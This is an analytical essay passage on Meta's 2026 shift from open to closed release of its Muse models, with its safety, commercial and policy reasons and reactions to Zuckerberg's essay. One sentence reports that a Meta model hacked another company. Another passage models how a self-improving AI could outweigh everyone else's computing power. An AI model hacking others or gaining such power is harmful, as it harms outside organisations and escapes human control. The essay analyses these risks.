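Safety is the best documented reason for not opening Muse Spark. In Bloomberg's *Meta AI chief sees opportunity in models' giving health advice* (2026), Wang said the model had shown elevated biological risks during development. He said Meta had reduced them before the release, but that the finding had helped inform the decision not to open the model. TelecomLive's *Meta's highest paid employee Alexandr Wang 'admits' the company's previous AI policy* quoted him as saying that early training had "triggered some high risk areas", particularly in biology. The headline said Wang had admitted that Meta's earlier policy "didn't work", but in the quoted words he was explaining only one decision about one model.

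Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* supports him. It rated the model high-risk for biology and chemistry, and some of the safeguards that lowered that rating work only if Meta runs the model. In a longer technical announcement, also called *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta judged the model safe "given its deployment context". Meta had not shown that the model would be safe in any other context, so keeping it closed followed from its evidence.

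But safety can't be the whole explanation. Zuckerberg had announced his more cautious attitude in July 2025, more than eight months before Muse Spark came out, so the finished model's test results can't have prompted it. Meta also made a later model of the same line, Muse Spark Open, openly available in October 2026, only six months after it kept the first one closed. Better safety training may explain that, as may the July 2026 release of Kimi K3, which had already given attackers a strong open model. The model card that Lambert quoted recommends adding further guardrails to Muse Spark Open, a job Meta had done itself for the closed model but now left to whoever ran the open one.

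Strong circumstantial evidence supports the commercial explanation. Meta built Muse Spark for its own products, where a distinctive assistant could attract users, and immediately began testing a paid interface with partners. By October it was selling access to its best models. In April, though, it had very little to sell, so if money influenced its first decision to withhold the weights, it was money Meta expected to make later by charging for access.

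Weak results for Llama explain the reorganisation better than they explain the closure, because a developer loses little by giving away a mediocre model. Still, Zuckerberg had expected outside developers to build tools around Llama that Meta could use. That benefit shrank as they left for Qwen, which gave Meta less reason to stay open. The rebuilding may also have interrupted the open releases. In the 2026 essay, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon" now that the new group was up and running.

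The theory that Meta closed its models because rivals had learned too much from Llama has the weakest evidence. TechRepublic's *Mark Zuckerberg* claimed that openness had backfired financially when DeepSeek released better and cheaper models based on Llama. DeepSeek trained a Llama model on R1's answers, but it built R1 on its own V3, which has a different design from Llama's. Neither Wang's statements nor Meta's announcements give this reason for closing the models. Zuckerberg complained in the essay that competitors copy innovations within months, so this concern may have played some part.

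Regulation probably mattered less than developers assumed. The European Union's AI Act exempts open source models from some duties, but Constantin pointed out in September that the exemption does not cover frontier models. Meta would therefore have gained little regulatory relief in Europe by opening its strongest model.

### Selling access

Meta now sells access to its models, so Zuckerberg's 2024 premise that this was not its business no longer holds. SnipVote's *Meta releases its first frontier model, Muse Wonder* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch story, reports that Meta charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Muse Wonder. Only Muse Code subscribers can use the stronger Muse Wonder Full. According to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), the model would come to Muse, the company's personal assistant, for paying subscribers first.

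If Meta published Muse Wonder's weights, hosting companies could sell the same model for less because they would not have to recover its training costs. Meta now faces the conflict that Zuckerberg once attributed to closed developers. The licence for Muse Spark Open is a way to manage that conflict. Lambert wrote that other developers of open models use similar revenue limits to make hosting companies share what they earn from reselling a model.

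Selling access is still a small business next to advertising, which brought in nearly all of Meta's revenue of about $165 billion in 2024. To earn 1% of that at $20 per million output tokens, Muse Wonder would have to generate more than 80 trillion tokens a year, not counting what customers pay for input. So Meta could afford to give the model away. But it would lose a new source of income that it evidently hopes will grow, and it would give rivals an assistant as good as the one in its own apps.

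### What Zuckerberg kept and changed in 2026

The 2026 essay covers jobs, data centres, government surveillance and the control of superintelligence, as well as open models. PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in 6,542 words and 16 of "open source". The five claims from 2024 fared differently:

| Claim in the 2024 letter | In the 2026 essay |
|---|---|
| Scrutiny | kept for computer security; for AI agents, scrutiny by users takes the place of inspecting weights |
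| Search-engine baseline | dropped |
| Balance of power | kept, and extended to the whole of society |
| Denial | dropped; he relies on chip export controls instead |
| Leadership | kept, with Meta's products alongside open models as the means |

Dropping the denial claim is a bigger change than it may look. Zuckerberg had argued that China would steal closed models anyway. His essay does not mention the theft of weights, although Meta by then had valuable weights to protect.

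In 2024 Zuckerberg's argument about the balance of power was that large institutions should be able to check small attackers. In 2026 he still wanted this for cyberattacks and terrorism, but he now worried most that a few companies or governments would control superintelligence, so he also wanted individuals to be able to check large institutions. These goals are in tension, because a state strong enough to stop every hacker may also be strong enough to oppress its citizens. Zuckerberg acknowledged this and hoped to resolve it by giving the government early access to new models without restricting what the public can use. That gives both sides better tools, but it does not determine which becomes stronger.

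Zuckerberg also changed what he meant by giving people AI. The letter was about weights that developers could download, modify and keep. In the essay, Meta promises everyone a personal agent that runs on Meta's computers, with a free version and more computing power for those who pay. People who only use an app can't examine the model, and they lose access if the company withdraws it. Developers who build on Muse Wonder now depend on Meta much as Meta depended on Apple. Zuckerberg promised a private mode in which even Meta could not read users' information, but someone who runs an open model at home doesn't need to trust such a promise.

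He proposed to auction the extra computing power so that it goes to whatever people "collectively find most valuable". But an auction measures value by what people will pay, so a law firm could outbid a student. That does little for a balance of power that is supposed to favour individuals.

In new governance proposals, Zuckerberg wrote that neither he nor anyone else should be the sole decision-maker on how superintelligence is deployed, and gave Meta's independent directors power over the safety criteria for releases. This could restrain a hasty open release, which nobody can undo. But Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta and can replace directors who disagree with him. The directors also only check releases against safety criteria, and nothing in the proposal requires them to ask whether a model that meets the criteria should be open.

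He also wanted developers to help the police identify people who misuse their systems, which developers can do only for models on their own servers.

### The problem of self-improving AI

Zuckerberg's most difficult new question was how to keep a balance of power once AI systems can improve themselves. He warned that a system working on its own efficiency might get 100 times as much intelligence out of the same computing power, and could then become more powerful than everyone else combined. He proposed that Meta and other companies devote the "significant majority" of their computing power to goals that people set.

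His own figure shows the difficulty. Suppose the self-improving system has a share *s* of the world's computing power and uses it *k* times as efficiently as everyone else. It outweighs the rest when

k × s > 1 − s, or s > 1 ÷ (k + 1)

With k = 100, the system needs slightly less than 1% of the total, so leaving people with 90%, or even 98%, would not preserve the balance unless the system's improvements quickly reached everyone else's models too.

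This is also a problem for the 2024 version of the claim, in which the side with more computing power wins if everybody has similar models, because a large enough difference in efficiency cancels that advantage. Publishing the improved models would be one way to spread the gains, which is a stronger case for openness than Zuckerberg made. But it would also give the improvements to attackers and to China, and he did not say whether Meta would publish them.

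### How people received the essay

Zuckerberg's essay appeared five days after Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company, which was poor timing for an optimistic account of AI safety. Fortune (2026) reported that critics derided the essay as fantastical. It predicted, for example, that everyone would soon have "invention superpowers". PPC Land objected that in 6,542 words about giving people power, Zuckerberg never mentioned advertising, the business that pays for Meta's AI. An assistant with information about its user's goals, health and finances would be valuable to advertisers, so readers had reason to ask how Meta would keep the assistant separate from its advertising business.

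Fortune (2026) suggested that Meta wanted to reassure investors that it could compete with the leading developers. It also expected Meta to use its commitment to open source to stand out from its closed rivals and win support from users and the government. Fortune may well be right about Meta's motives, but they have no bearing on whether the arguments for open models are good. Zuckerberg had already been open about Meta's interests in 2024.

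Supporters mostly backed open models in general, more than Zuckerberg's wider philosophy. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, for example, wanted shared access without dependence on Meta. Lambert welcomed the October release as the return of American open models. He estimated that it and Beam, from the American startup Reflection, had roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. He also wrote that developers adopt Western open models far more readily than Chinese ones of similar size and ability, so Meta had a good chance of winning users if its licence did not put them off.

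Zuckerberg continued the argument in a September interview for the Sources podcast, criticising laboratories for "training more advanced models, and then not even releasing them". He called this "quite dangerous", according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is 'quite dangerous'*. He was defending wide access, though not necessarily open weights. Muse Wonder met that standard, since anyone could pay to use it, but by the standard of the 2024 letter it was a closed model like those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

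### What follows from Meta's change of course

Zuckerberg's decision to keep Muse Spark closed does not make any of his five claims false. His claims that outsiders find faults in open models and that China could steal closed ones, for example, depend on facts that Meta's release policy doesn't change.

His conduct does say something about how much he relied on the claims. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader in early 2026 thought it equally likely that Zuckerberg would favour open models even at a real cost to Meta, or that he favoured them mainly because they suited the company. The reader expects the committed Zuckerberg to close a flagship model 20% of the time, perhaps after an alarming safety test, and the pragmatic one 60% of the time. After the closure, the probability that he was committed falls to

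(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 25%

The closure is a reason to put less weight on Zuckerberg's word, but it gives no new reason to doubt the arguments that don't depend on his word, with one exception. Meta knows things about its models that outsiders don't, so if Wang's account is right, the closure is also evidence that some models had become too dangerous to release without further work. That is directly relevant to the letter's case for open release.

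Meta's 2024 support for open models was conditional. Three months before the letter, Zuckerberg had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would not open a model if a change in its abilities made that irresponsible. The letter's case for releasing Llama 3.1 also depended on the release adding little danger, giving away no lead and costing Meta no sales. Muse Wonder met at most some of these conditions, because Meta was selling it and it was well ahead of the open models that Chinese developers could already download. Meta's behaviour fits the view that openness was the right policy for a company in its position in 2024 much better than the view that it was the right policy for every leading developer.

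Meta's decision to keep its best model closed weakens the letter's advice to companies more than its advice to governments. Zuckerberg wanted lawmakers to leave developers free to publish their models, and a developer can defend that freedom without always using it. But he also told other companies that open models are the path forward, which is harder to argue while Meta withholds its own best model.

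### Opening the second-best model

By October 2026, Meta's policy was to publish a good model once it had a stronger closed one, which fits some of its 2024 claims better than others.

This approach is consistent with the search-engine baseline and with caution generally, because the weights that can't be recalled belong to the less capable model. It can also give defenders a head start if they use the stronger model to repair their systems before its weights come out. But it allows only partial public scrutiny. Researchers can examine Muse Spark Open, and some faults they find may also exist in newer Muse models, but they can't look inside the most capable one.

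The policy fits the balance-of-power claim less well. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that open release would give everybody models of a similar generation. Now people who can pay get a better model than people who rely on downloads, and Meta decides who may keep using it. The policy fits the denial claim worst. If closing a model could not keep it from China, closing Muse Wonder would protect Meta's sales but add no security against China.

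Meta's decision to keep Muse Wonder closed may have protected a few months of the American frontier lead, but it left China with the best open model. Lambert placed Muse Wonder behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks, and placed Muse Spark Open, the model Meta did publish, behind the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. If Meta had published Muse Wonder in October, it would probably have been the best open model in the world.

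Delay would be easier to reconcile with the letter if Meta followed a schedule. Meta published Muse Spark Open about two months after announcing the plan in August, and developers could rely on a promise to publish each model after a similar wait. Meta has made no such promise for Muse Spark 1.3, and Wang's comments suggest that Muse Wonder will not follow that schedule.
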